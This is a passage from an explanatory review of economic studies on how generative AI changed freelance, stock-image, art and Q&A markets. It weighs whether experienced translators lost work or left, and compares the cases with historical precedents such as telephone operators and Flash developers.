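An extra dollar on the bid reduced a freelancer's chances by almost the same proportion in both periods, so these clients did not become more sensitive to price, although commoditization predicts they would. In the simulation, when proposals reveal nothing, clients hire freelancers with the best reputations 2.2 percent more often and newcomers 6.7 percent less often. The simulation holds the value of reputation at its level before ChatGPT, so the real shift may have been larger.

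Reputation may also have gained value because clients now receive more applications. The average job attracted 63 after ChatGPT's release, up from 29, and the platform lists applicants mainly by reputation. A busy client who reads only the top of the list will hire more people with good records, whatever he thinks of the proposals. The estimates in the table include only applications that clients probably looked at, which should remove much of this effect, but the researchers had to infer from clicks and rankings which ones those were. Established freelancers benefit under either explanation.

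Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found a weaker version of the same shift. They studied the launch of the same proposal-writing tool with eight months of data, including more than 5 million cover letters for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only paying subscribers above a certain level could use the tool, so the researchers compared them with other freelancers. The tool made letters match the job description much more closely, and it most helped freelancers who had written the least tailored letters.

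Across the platform, the link between a tailored letter and getting an interview weakened by 51 percent, and the link with getting hired by 79 percent. Freelancers had used the tool for only 17 percent of letters, but clients couldn't tell which ones. A freelancer's rank by past reviews became about 5 percent more predictive of getting an interview, but no more predictive of getting hired. Cui and colleagues suggest that the shift may favour established workers at the expense of newcomers, but a change this small, and limited to interviews, can't have moved much work between them.

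AI doesn't always make applicants harder to judge. In experiments on hiring and startup investing, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) found that giving applicants and founders access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4 to 9 percent less accurate at picking the better ones. But accuracy improved when the applicants and founders came from countries where English is not the main language. In the paper's theory, the result depends on whether AI improves experts' writing more than other people's. One plausible explanation is that ChatGPT let some people show expertise that their poor English had hidden. This could matter on freelance platforms, where many people apply in a second language, and it would help skilled newcomers as much as skilled veterans. However, Cui and colleagues point out that the employers in these experiments knew who had used AI, while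 clients on Freelancer.com don't.

### Why do the two platforms disagree?

The Upwork study suggests that reputation now matters less to clients and price matters more, while on Freelancer.com reputation came to matter more and the effect of price stayed the same. The Freelancer.com evidence on reputation is more direct, because Galdin and Silbert could see every applicant for a job, with their bid, proposal and reputation score, and which one the client chose. Siddiq and Zhang could see only how many contracts each Upwork freelancer won, so their estimate for reputation reflects both clients' preferences and the decline of whole occupations.

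The two studies also cover different work. Galdin and Silbert studied only coding, which has fairly low exposure scores in the Upwork study, at 0.05 for software developers and 0.31 for web developers, compared with 0.80 for translators. In early 2024, a client who needed an online payment page still had to find someone who could build it, so if the proposals all looked good, he had reason to check the reviews. A client who thinks any translator with ChatGPT will translate a catalogue acceptably can ignore the reviews and hire the cheapest. In Fukui and colleagues' terms, translation may already have been much more standardized than coding.

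The coding data also end in July 2024, before the period when Siddiq and Zhang find the largest shift towards cheaper freelancers. AI has become much better at programming since then, so clients may now treat programmers more like translators. The shift could also reverse in work where poor quality eventually becomes apparent. Kokkodis and Ransbotham (2023) found that clients on a freelance platform tend to try cheaper, less reputable workers first and turn to more reputable ones after a bad experience. There is no sign of such a reversal on Upwork up to March 2026.

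The loss of written signals can't explain why experienced translators lost more work than others in 2023, because it should have pushed clients towards people with long track records. Commoditization could explain it, but mainly for experienced translators who charged more than beginners. If clients stopped valuing reviews, they would have been as likely to hire a veteran as a newcomer at the same price.

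## Did experienced freelancers lose work or leave?

Experienced translators may have lost work because clients stopped paying for experience. Qiao and colleagues instead suggest in their abstract that experienced translators were more likely than others to leave the market, which is called selective exit. That would change what the finding means, because a translator who leaves for a good salaried job has lost much less than her empty work history implies. But Qiao and colleagues counted the jobs that translators accepted, not the translators who left. Researchers who could see applications found that high-skill freelancers withdrew less than others. That makes lost work the more likely explanation, although their results cover many kinds of freelance work, not just translation.

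### Four ways to accept fewer jobs

A freelancer's work history on the platform lists only jobs that a client offered and the freelancer accepted. It leaves out failed proposals and declined invitations. The history alone therefore can't show which of at least four possible reasons explains a drop in a translator's accepted jobs, but other records would.

| What happened | Her applications | Her success rate | Her jobs in other fields |
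|---|---|---|---|
| Clients offer her less work | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| She looks for less work | Fall | Steady | Steady |
| She moves to another field | Fall in translation, rise elsewhere | Steady | Rise |
| She leaves the platform | Stop | None | Stop |

Even with these records, a researcher could have trouble telling whether a freelancer lost work or chose to leave. If clients post a fifth fewer translation jobs, a translator may send a fifth fewer applications without having lost interest. Established freelancers also get work through invitations. One who relies on them can lose half her income without sending fewer applications, so the researcher would need to know how many invitations she received and how many she declined.

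Qiao and colleagues estimated the change in the share of each person's jobs that were in translation. Once the swapped column headings are corrected, this share fell by about 3 percentage points among less experienced translators and 8 points among experienced ones, relative to construction designers. The measure mostly reflects how often people had any translation work, rather than whether they changed fields, because the researchers recorded the share as zero in any month without a translation job, whether the person had done other work or none. Translators had a translation job in only about 19 percent of months, and in those months translation made up about 89 percent of their jobs on average. A count of their other jobs would show whether they had moved, but the comparison by experience doesn't include one.

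A long gap between jobs is also easier to interpret for a busy freelancer than for an occasional one. Suppose jobs arrive at random, and experienced translators average one a month while less experienced ones average 0.18, as in the earlier example. An experienced translator would then go six months without work by chance only about once in 400 cases (e^−6), so a gap that long almost certainly means something has changed. A less experienced translator would have such a gap about a third of the time (e^−1.08). Counting long gaps as departures would therefore mistake many occasional freelancers for people who have left.

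The timing of translators' losses doesn't show whether they lost work or left, either. The losses grew during 2023, and Qiao and colleagues suggest that employers needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator. But the losses would also have grown if translators had left gradually.

### Why might experienced workers leave first?

A freelancer has a reason to stay on a platform as long as it pays her more than she could earn elsewhere. In the invented example below, AI lowers the hourly rates of an experienced translator and a novice, and each compares the new rate with what they could earn elsewhere.

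| | Rate before AI | Rate after AI | Rate elsewhere | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced translator | 40 | 28 | 35 | Leaves |
| Novice | 20 | 19 | 18 | Stays |
| Experienced translator whose experience is worth nothing elsewhere | 40 | 28 | 18 | Stays |

In the first case, the experienced translator leaves because another employer, such as a law firm, will pay for what she knows. On the platform, she appears to have lost all her work, but her pay has fallen by only 5 an hour, or 12.5 percent. In the last row, other employers would pay her no more than a novice, so she stays on the platform at 28 an hour and would leave only if her rate fell below 18. The novice, already at 19, would leave first if rates kept falling.

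However, a better outside option isn't enough to make the experienced translator leave first. In the example, AI also cuts her rate by 30 percent and his by only 5 percent. If it had cut both by 11 percent, she would earn 35.60 and stay, while he would earn 17.80 and leave. When the cuts are equal, who leaves first depends on how far each person's rate can fall before the alternative becomes better. Exit is therefore not really a rival explanation to levelling or commoditization. Something must first reduce her pay on the platform by more than his, unless she leaves because she expects that to happen.

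Reviews give her a reason to stay, because she can't take them to another market. Suppose she would have to work for a year at 20 before new clients would pay her 35. Compared with staying at 28, she would earn 8 less an hour in the first year and 7 more an hour after that, so she would break even a little more than two years after leaving. A beginner with three reviews gives up almost nothing by leaving. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that freelancers leave quickly when pay falls, but that some long-term participants, who work hours comparable to a full-time job, tolerate worse conditions.

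Qiao and colleagues themselves give foresight as the reason, citing a 2005 study by Timothy Dunne, Shawn Klimek and Mark Roberts. That study covers exit from regional manufacturing markets, and "experience" there means what a producer already had when it entered. A company that ran other plants before opening a new one has little in common with a translator who has done four hundred jobs. The study is a reason to look for the same pattern among freelancers, but it is not evidence that experienced freelancers notice a threat sooner.

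The economists Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff gave a different reason in 1985. They showed that when demand is shrinking, a larger firm may leave before a smaller one even if both are equally efficient. Suppose one firm makes two units a year and another makes one, every unit costs 10, and neither firm can change its size without closing. The price is *D* minus the number of units sold, and *D* falls every year. While both firms operate, the price is *D* − 3, so both start losing money when *D* drops below 13. Alone, the large firm could break even until *D* reached 12, and the small one until *D* reached 11. Both know that the small firm can hold out longer, so the large firm has nothing to gain from enduring losses and leaves as soon as *D* drops below 13.

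The argument about the large firm doesn't apply well to freelance translators, even though an experienced translator with a lot of work resembles that firm. It depends on firms being unable to shrink, but a freelancer can take fewer jobs. It also depends on there being so few competitors that one departure raises the price for those who remain. Thousands of translators compete on these platforms, so none of them gains by waiting for a particular rival to leave.

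### What applications show

*Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024) uses records of applications, which Qiao and colleagues lacked. It studies incumbents on Upwork, freelancers who were already active before ChatGPT's release. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the data covered 312,143 freelancers and about 6.6 million monthly records. Incumbents sent 51 to 62 percent fewer applications after the release, and the drop lasted nearly a year.

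Some drop in applications is expected, because any group of freelancers chosen for being active at one time will send fewer applications later as people leave the platform. In slides from October 2024, Yiu and colleagues allowed for this by using data from June 2021 to May 2022 as a comparison. That removes ordinary turnover, but not other differences between the two periods, such as a weaker market for online work. The drop also may not be a mass departure, since the slides describe incumbents as more selective about where they applied, and a freelancer can send half as many proposals without leaving. According to Knowledge at Wharton, total earnings and contracts on the platform held steady.

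Yiu and colleagues found that where demand had fallen, incumbents moved to other kinds of work and withdrew from the platform. Where more freelancers arrived to compete, incumbents were less likely to cut back and sought lower-value jobs instead. This suggests that those who withdrew did so because they were losing work.

*Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, the published version of the study, reports that high-skill freelancers were less likely than others to reduce their participation or change fields. Yiu and colleagues attribute this to higher adjustment costs, because these freelancers' knowledge is tied to one kind of work. Selective exit would predict the opposite if skilled and experienced freelancers behaved alike.

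Skill here means the level that clients had asked for in a freelancer's earlier jobs, which is not the same as experience. The 2024 slides measure experience separately, by the number of jobs completed before ChatGPT, much as Qiao and colleagues did. More experienced freelancers made smaller changes to the mix of fields they applied to, and were more likely to adopt AI within their existing field, as measured by AI-related words in their profiles. The slides give no figures on whether experienced freelancers left more often.

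Hui and colleagues' study, which also used Upwork data and a similar measure of skill, helps interpret the result for skill. It found that writers and designers whose past clients had asked for more skill lost more jobs than others did. If high-skill freelancers lost more jobs while cutting their participation less, they were probably turned down more often. The two studies cover different samples, and the extra losses in Hui and colleagues' study may partly reflect how it handled months with no work. Still, this is the best available evidence on the question, and it suggests that skilled freelancers lost work rather than gave it up.

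The study's versions disagree about whether freelancers moved to lower-value or higher-value work. In the 2025 revision of the preprint, freelancers who faced more competition turned to lower-value jobs, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that this was especially noticeable among the higher-skilled. In the published version, freelancers more exposed to AI turned to higher-value contracts, but the high-skilled were less likely to do so. Neither version describes skilled freelancers leaving at a higher rate.

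### Clients left before freelancers did

Liu and colleagues' data allow another test, because they include clients' job posts as well as freelancers' bids. In the submarkets most exposed to ChatGPT, posts fell by 20 percent and bids by about 15 percent, and the average number of bids per job rose by about 15 percent. If freelancers had left faster than the work disappeared, competition for each job would have fallen. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, which used 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023 according to The Decoder, also found that competition rose.

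Liu and colleagues also found that job posts in the exposed submarkets fell by about 10 percent as soon as ChatGPT appeared and then by roughly another 5 percent a month. Bids showed no detectable immediate fall, and then declined by about 3.5 percent a month. If many freelancers had foreseen the threat and left early, bids should have fallen at least as soon as posts did. These figures have no comparison group, so other changes in late 2022 could have affected them. They also combine veterans with beginners, so a few experienced freelancers could have left early without visibly affecting the total.

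Liu and colleagues found more movement between fields than Yiu and colleagues did. They compared freelancers by rating and by whether they had earned money on the platform before ChatGPT. Among people whose earlier bids had all been in exposed submarkets, the programming share of bids rose by 10.8 percentage points for those with earnings and fell by 0.7 points for those without. Freelancers who had depended on exposed work and did not switch fields lost about a fifth of their monthly income from the platform, while those who switched earned about 12 percent more per bid and had no significant loss of income.

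The two studies may cover different people. Yiu and colleagues' high-skill freelancers are specialists whose clients had asked for experts. Liu and colleagues compare people who had earned something with people who may never have won a job. A freelancer with a few good writing contracts could use ChatGPT to try programming, but a patent translation specialist who changed fields would give up most of what made her valuable.

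Sajjad Hossain, a 24-year-old student and one of the Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, switched from graphic design to academic writing because much of the well-paid basic design work had disappeared. He said freelancers he knew had once refused to design a logo for less than five dollars, but some now charged one. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template websites and AI. A researcher who saw only his design jobs would record that he had left, but he was still freelancing, and falling prices had pushed him out of design.

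### Designers and an AI logo maker

The most direct evidence on who leaves comes from a study of an older kind of AI. *Threatened by AI*, by Lysyakov and Viswanathan, examines a platform where clients ran contests and paid a cash award for the best design. The platform then introduced an AI system that made simple logos, so clients with modest needs no longer had to run a contest.

Some designers who had mostly entered contests for simple logos left the platform, while others kept entering them. Designers who had also entered contests for complex logos or other kinds of design moved towards the complex contests. Successful designers submitted more entries to each contest and made their designs more complex and more emotionally expressive. Unsuccessful ones entered more contests without changing the quality of their work. *Design AI Poses a Threat to Human Designers' Jobs* (2022), a summary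 from the University of Maryland's business school, reports that less experienced designers were more likely to leave.

Qiao and colleagues suggest the reverse for translators. The difference may lie in what each AI could do. The logo maker took over the cheap end of the market and left harder contests for capable designers to move into. In 2023, ChatGPT could do most of a translator's ordinary work, including the jobs that experienced translators used to win, so those without a specialism such as law or medicine had less other work to move into. The logo study included only designers who were active both before and after the AI arrived. It therefore misses anyone who left at once, and can't rule out that a few experienced designers were the first to leave.

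### The freelancers missing from the data

Survivorship bias, the error that arises when data include only those who stayed, affects all three main studies. Hui and colleagues downloaded Upwork profiles in April 2023, and Siddiq and Zhang's profiles date from March 2026, so neither sample includes accounts that had closed before those dates. Qiao and colleagues, whose records run to the end of October 2023, found their freelancers through a platform's search tool, so their sample is probably also missing accounts that had closed before they searched.

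A freelancer who stops working but leaves her account open still appears in the data, with no work recorded for those months. The data exclude only people whose profiles disappeared, so their losses aren't counted.

How account closures affect the comparison depends on which freelancers left. Suppose 20 percent of one group close their accounts and the rest lose a fifth of their work. The group has then lost 36 percent of its work, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If only 5 percent of another group close their accounts and the rest also lose a fifth of their work, that group has lost 24 percent.

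| | Experienced: real loss | Beginners: real loss | Experienced: loss in the data | Beginners: loss in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced freelancers close accounts | 36% | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| More beginners close accounts | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |

The data don't show whether experienced freelancers or beginners closed their accounts more often. If experienced freelancers did, the studies understate how much more work they lost than beginners, though not necessarily how much more they were harmed, since some of those who left may have found better jobs. If beginners did, the studies overstate the difference in lost work, because the beginners who did worst are no longer in the sample.

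Beginners probably leave more often in normal times. Liu and colleagues report that most freelancers bid only briefly after registering, and that only 132,260 of about two million placed bids both before and after ChatGPT's release. This turnover needn't bias a difference-in-differences estimate, because comparing translation with construction design removes most of its effect if beginners close their accounts at the same rate in both. Any extra closures that ChatGPT caused in translation, the exposed occupation, would bias the estimate, and the logo study gives some reason to expect more of those among beginners.

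The bias should be smallest for Hui and colleagues, who collected their data less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It could be much larger for Siddiq and Zhang, whose freelancers had more than three years to leave. Siddiq and Zhang also included only freelancers who had a contract in 2022. If freelancers with strong profiles were more likely to leave because they found good jobs elsewhere, the gap between strong and weak profiles may have narrowed by more than Siddiq and Zhang estimate.

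Interviews have the same weakness. All thirty of the Bangladeshi freelancers had active profiles. Of the sixteen who thought AI was replacing freelance work, eleven said it was happening to others, such as beginners, people who did not update their skills, or people in other lines of work. People who had already given up freelancing might have disagreed, but the interviews did not include them.

Platform records would be better evidence than a survey of whether experienced freelancers lost work or left. For each translator, Upwork could compare the dates of her last application, last invitation and last contract, including for accounts that have since closed. If experienced translators chose to leave, their applications should have stopped while clients were still inviting them to work. A survey of translators and illustrators about their plans to leave would help only if it recorded years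 of experience and reached people who had already left. Plans also differ from departures, since a translator may talk about leaving for years but stay because of her reviews.

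## How does the departure of experienced workers change a market?

When experienced freelancers leave a market, by choice or because clients stop hiring them, the mix of workers changes, so averages can rise or fall even if no individual worker changes. In the invented example below, a market starts with ten experienced workers, whose work has a quality of 9, and ten novices, whose work has a quality of 5.

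| | Experienced workers | Novices | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 at quality 9 | 10 at quality 5 | 7.0 |
| Five experienced workers leave | 5 at quality 9 | 10 at quality 5 | 6.3 |
| Five leave and AI improves the novices | 5 at quality 9 | 10 at quality 6.5 | 7.3 |

When the five leave, average quality falls although nobody's work gets worse. If AI also raises the novices' quality to 6.5, the average ends up higher than it started. But a client who needs quality 9, perhaps to translate a contract, now has half as many people to choose from.

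### Misleading averages

The average price also falls when experienced workers leave. If ten experienced workers charge $40 an hour and ten novices charge $20, the average rate is $30. After five experienced workers leave, the average is $26.67, which is 11 percent lower even though no one has cut their rate.

New customers can also lower the average price. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) reports that average prices on a Chinese platform for commissioned art fell by 64 percent after generative AI arrived, while orders and total revenue rose. Most of the growth came from personal rather than business orders. If a platform sells 100 illustrations to businesses at $100 each and then gains 200 personal orders at $10 each, its average price falls by 60 percent, even though no business pays less. Artists on the Chinese platform may also have cut their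 prices, but the fall in the average doesn't show by how much.

Something similar happened on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. Among people who had mostly asked questions, the average number of answers per person rose, but the researchers acknowledge that this was because some people stopped answering and others started. The 2,802 who answered in both years wrote about as many answers each as before, 2.77 in the first year and 2.75 in the second. Another 4,506 people, who had averaged 1.83 answers, stopped answering, and 611 people started. These figures imply that the group's total number of answers fell by about 43 percent, from roughly 16,000 to 9,100.

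To find out whether workers are earning less, a researcher has to follow the same people over time, as Qiao and colleagues did, and count those who leave the market.

### When clients can't recognize good work

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of secondhand cars to show how a market can lose the sellers of its best goods. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and pushes the price down further. Economists call this adverse selection.

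Generative AI could set off the same process by bringing in newcomers. For example, a market might have ten experienced translators whose work is worth $90 to a client and ten novices whose work is worth $50. Clients can't tell them apart, so they pay everyone the average value, $70. The experienced translators could earn $65 elsewhere, so they stay. If AI then lets ten more people of novice quality enter, the average value falls to about $63, the experienced translators leave, and the price drops to $50. The translators who left would have accepted $65 for work worth $90 to clients.

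If AI instead raised the value of every novice's work to $65, the average would be $73 and the experienced translators would stay. The University of Florida (2026) describes a market model with a similar result, in which poor AI content from novices hurts both consumers and professionals, while better AI could help both.

Adverse selection drives the best sellers out of a market only when clients can't judge quality before they pay, good and bad sellers get about the same price, and the best sellers have better options elsewhere. Reviews weaken the first two conditions because clients can see a veteran's record and pay more for her work. Reviews don't help a talented newcomer who has none, so on a freelance platform adverse selection should drive away able beginners before it drives away veterans.

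Reviews work less well when clients can't judge the finished work. A shop owner who doesn't read the target language may give five stars to a fluent translation full of mistakes. A freelancer could also build a good record and then start handing in unchecked AI output.

In some markets buyers can recognize poor work, so it doesn't drag down the price of good work. *Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one in six uploads to CGTrader, which sells digital 3D models, was AI-generated in the year to May 2026. These models made up only 2.6 percent of sales and about 1.1 percent of revenue, so they sold for less than half the average price. Of CGTrader's customers, 20 percent had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, while 5 percent had tried one that worked well.

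Self-published fiction on Amazon comes closer to Akerlof's conditions. None of the 14,419 books in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) disclosed whether they contained AI text, so the researchers had to use detection software. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so average revenue per book fell by more than half. That average could fall without established authors earning less, because many new books may sell only a few copies. But books without AI text did lose sales, and they lost the most in the genres with the most AI. The study does not report whether experienced authors stopped publishing.

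### Image marketplaces

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, measured sellers, output, sales and quality on one of the largest platforms for stock images, which businesses license for articles and advertisements. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would allow AI-generated images if artists labelled them, but it kept these images out of markets for images of real brands. The researchers could therefore compare searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images could compete, with searches such as "Starbucks", where they could not. Their data cover about 3.3 million images by 62,124 artists.

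An abstract for a 2026 talk by Goldberg, Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), gives the latest estimates.

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers gained because the platform charges the same price for every image and they found more and better ones. The gain may be smaller than the number of new images suggests, since the AI images tended to resemble one another.

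Goldberg and Lam conclude from a rise in the average quality of non-AI images that the weaker non-AI artists left. This evidence is indirect, because average quality would also rise if the same artists improved, or if weaker artists stayed but uploaded fewer images. They measure quality by predicting, from an image's content, how likely it would have been to sell before AI images arrived, so images like those buyers already wanted score higher. The fall in the number of active non-AI artists may also partly reflect artists switching to AI and fewer new ones joining.

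The composition problem also affects the sales figures. The number of non-AI artists and their total sales fell by almost the same percentage, so average sales per artist barely changed. But if the artists who left had sold only half as much as the average, the more successful artists who stayed would have lost about 16 percent of their sales.

Some of the decline came in the six months after the platform's announcement, before it began accepting AI images. During that time, the number of artists uploading non-AI images fell by 16 percent compared with the brand markets, and average quality rose slightly. Artists may have foreseen the competition, as Qiao and colleagues suggest translators did. If so, the rise in quality suggests that weaker artists left first.

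Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, compared illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, after an anime-style image generator launched in October 2022. Comics need characters to look the same in every panel, and the generator did this badly. AI works soon made up about 22 percent of new illustrations but 4 percent of new comics. Illustrators who were already on the site uploaded about 10 percent fewer works than they otherwise would have.

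The most productive 1 percent of illustrators reduced their uploads by about 15 percent, while the bottom half increased theirs by 7 percent. The researchers used a Poisson regression, so the result does not depend on adding one to upload counts to handle months without uploads. They also compared illustrators with equally productive comic artists, which should remove most reversion to the mean. The study provides better evidence of larger losses at the top than either founding study, though it ranks illustrators by how much they uploaded before the launch, not by experience or skill.

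Pixiv's illustrators had less to gain from each new work because bookmarks per illustration fell by roughly 30 percent, and many artists turn that attention into paid subscriptions. Uploads by illustrators who mostly linked to commercial sites fell by 14 percent. AI users who had joined after the launch uploaded about 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Fewer than one in 200 established illustrators became mainly AI users.

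The study can't show who left Pixiv, however, because it drops each artist from the data after her last upload. An illustrator who quit in December 2022 is missing from the later months instead of being counted as uploading nothing. If the generator made illustrators quit more often than comic artists, the true fall in uploads was larger than 10 percent. The increase in the bottom half could also be partly due to its least active members leaving.

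Marginal artists probably left the stock image platform, while the most productive artists on Pixiv cut back. Both could happen in the same market. An occasional seller who earns a few dollars a year has little reason to continue once her sales fall, while someone who earns a living there may stay but produce less.

### Question sites

Nobody pays for answers on Stack Overflow, but contributors build a reputation, and their past posts show how experienced they are. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with similar ones that ChatGPT should have affected less, such as its Russian-language version and two mathematics sites. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to those sites. The average fall over the period depended on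 how many posts the user had already written.

| Author's previous posts | Change in posts |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

People with some experience reduced their posting more than first-time posters did, but the most experienced reduced it less than those in the middle. Among people with more than ten posts, answers fell more than questions did. The researchers suggest that answering became less rewarding as fewer programmers visited the site to see the answers. Votes on posts did not change noticeably, so the average quality of posts probably stayed about the same even as their number fell.

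Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found instead that newer users were the ones leaving. Using the same months a year earlier as a comparison, they showed that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release. Questions also became more complex, judging by the share of long words. The two studies may disagree because they define experience differently. Burtch and colleagues measured the age of accounts asking questions, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted all the posts a person had written. Someone who joined in 2015 and asked two questions would therefore count as experienced only in the first study.

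Burtch and colleagues, however, found no decline in programming communities on Reddit, a discussion site with stronger social ties. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent in posts seeking information there.

Experienced contributors who become less active do not necessarily lose their advantage over newcomers. Kim, Vitale and colleagues separately studied people who had mostly answered questions before ChatGPT. Their output fell immediately by about 0.2 answers per person a week, from nearly 4 a year earlier. But the share of their answers that the person asking marked as the best solution rose by about 2 percentage points, while the share for people who had mostly asked questions fell by 2 points. Established answerers may have become more selective about which questions they answered, or askers may have come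 to trust them more as AI-written answers spread.

### Who will be the next experts?

If veterans leave, novices have to replace them, and freelancers learn mostly through paid work. *From Producing to Validating* argues that AI takes away this practice. A client who used to hire a writer now generates the article himself and pays her less to correct it, so she spends her time fixing the AI's errors instead of learning to write. As AI improves, the client also needs fewer corrections, so she may not learn to write or develop a new skill to replace writing.

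Translators went through this before ChatGPT. As machine translation improved, agencies increasingly asked them to correct its output for less than the price of a fresh translation, even though, according to the paper, corrections can take more care.

However, this is a position paper and does not measure anyone's skill. Its claims about what clients now ask for rest on interviews that its author has not yet published. Its argument also leaves open whether correcting drafts teaches people anything. If finding a hidden mistake takes skill, a novice might acquire that skill by doing it every day, provided someone tells her which mistakes she missed, which a client who can't read the translation won't do.

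Better evidence comes from the customer support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, some of whom apparently learned from their AI assistant. But they were handling real customers throughout and saw whether each suggestion solved the problem. In programming, by contrast, Kim, Vitale and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that people who rely too heavily on AI become worse at understanding and debugging code. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow answers from people who had mostly asked questions became more similar to ChatGPT's, and the share that askers accepted kept falling over the following year. If these people had been learning by answering with AI, that share should eventually have recovered. But the similarity does not prove that they used AI, and askers might have preferred established contributors regardless of the answers' quality.

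A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose two novices a year become experts and each then works for 15 years, so that the market has 30 experts. If AI halves the number of novices who become experts, one expert joins each year while two retire. The market has 27 experts after three years and 15 after fifteen. Freelance records cover little more than three years since ChatGPT's release, so they could not yet show much of a shortage even if novices had already stopped learning as they used to. Fewer entry-level jobs in firms would reduce the supply further, because many freelancers first learn their trade as employees.

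## What happened to experienced workers in earlier technological changes?

Economists have followed some workers affected by earlier technologies for five or ten years. In several cases, people already in an occupation lost more than newcomers, which makes the finding about experienced translators less surprising. In other cases, age and seniority made no difference, or newcomers lost more.

The main reason to expect veterans to lose is that some skills, which economists call vintage human capital, are useful only with one generation of technology. The size of the loss depends on how much of a person's experience carries over to the next. Suppose a veteran earns $40 an hour, a novice earns $25, and the difference pays for the veteran's knowledge of a program that every client uses. If clients switch to a new program, the veteran's pay drops to $25 and the novice's stays the same. If $10 of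 the $15 difference had instead paid for understanding the clients' business, which the new program doesn't affect, the veteran would lose only $5.

Levelling also shrinks the veteran's lead, but by improving the novice's work. With vintage human capital, the novice can overtake the veteran by learning the new technology first.

Few historical studies measure experience directly. They usually compare older workers with younger ones, people already in a job with later entrants, or well-paid workers with their colleagues. Qiao and colleagues instead measured experience by the number of past jobs.

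### Weavers and telephone operators

Hand-loom weavers are probably the best-known victims of a machine. According to *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (Allen, 2018), a growing supply of yarn in the 1780s led to more hand weaving and higher earnings, and the 1790s became the weavers' "golden age". Those earnings made it more profitable to develop a power loom. Suppose a loom costs 10 a week and saves half of one weaver's labour. When weavers earn 15 a week, it saves 7.50, which is less than it costs, but when they earn 25, it saves 12.50. High pay therefore made even early, inefficient looms worth buying. The power loom then reduced the value of the weavers' skills and left many of them poor.

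In Allen's account, a skill premium can encourage the invention that eliminates it. But a fall in a whole trade's earnings doesn't show whether its experienced workers lost more than its beginners.

The history of telephone operators allows a comparison between people who already had the job and those who came later. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women in the early 1900s. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. Because cities changed over at different times, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could separate the effect of the switches from national trends. It also linked census records to find out what individual operators were doing later.

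Women who were already operators suffered most. A decade later, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. Women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have jobs as earlier generations, because clerical and service work grew as switchboard work disappeared. In *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a brief on the same research, Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that local economies kept absorbing new workers despite fears at the time that the opportunities had gone for good.

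Many of the "experienced" operators in this comparison, however, must have had only a few years in the job. In 1910 about 80 percent of female operators in the telephone industry were between 16 and 25, according to figures that *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) cites from the same study. The comparison shows that losing a job one has already learned is worse than never having had it, but it doesn't show that an operator with ten years' service lost more than one with a single year. By 1940 the share aged 16 to 25 had fallen to 30 percent, which suggests that the occupation had largely stopped attracting or hiring young women.

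### Flash developers

Freelancers who specialized in Flash are the closest precedent for translators who work through online platforms today. Flash was Adobe's software for making web animations, games and advertisements, and it took months or years to learn. On April 29, 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced that the iPhone and iPad would not support it. *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) tracks the aftermath on a large online labour market, using data on applications, hours and pay.

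Over the next five years, job posts that asked for Flash fell by more than 80 percent. Yet the number of applicants per job stayed about the same, and so did the hourly rate. Many developers had moved to other work, and newcomers chose other skills. Developers who still worked in Flash increased their average Flash hours from about 40 a month to nearly 60.

Horton and Tambe then compared 1,397 developers who had used Flash before the announcement with 1,342 freelancers who had not but had similar pay, hours, earnings and numbers of applications. Flash developers' hourly pay across all their work did not change. Their hours fell by about 10 percent, and the estimated drop for someone who had worked only in Flash was about 20 percent. Both figures leave out months without work. When the researchers included those months, they still found a loss, but the estimates were imprecise.

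Flash developers were no more likely than the comparison group to leave the platform. The most specialized ones sent about 10 percent more applications and applied for jobs less like their previous ones. Because they were also working fewer hours, this suggests that they had lost work rather than given it up. This is some evidence against selective exit, at least among people who could look for other kinds of work on the same platform.

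The effects differed by age. Horton and Tambe estimated age from the year each person finished school and divided the developers into thirds. The oldest third lost both hourly pay and hours, while the youngest third seem to have gained a little of both. These estimates are rougher than the overall ones because each group contains fewer than 500 Flash developers. Age is also an imperfect measure of experience with Flash, since a person twenty years out of school might have learned it in 2009.

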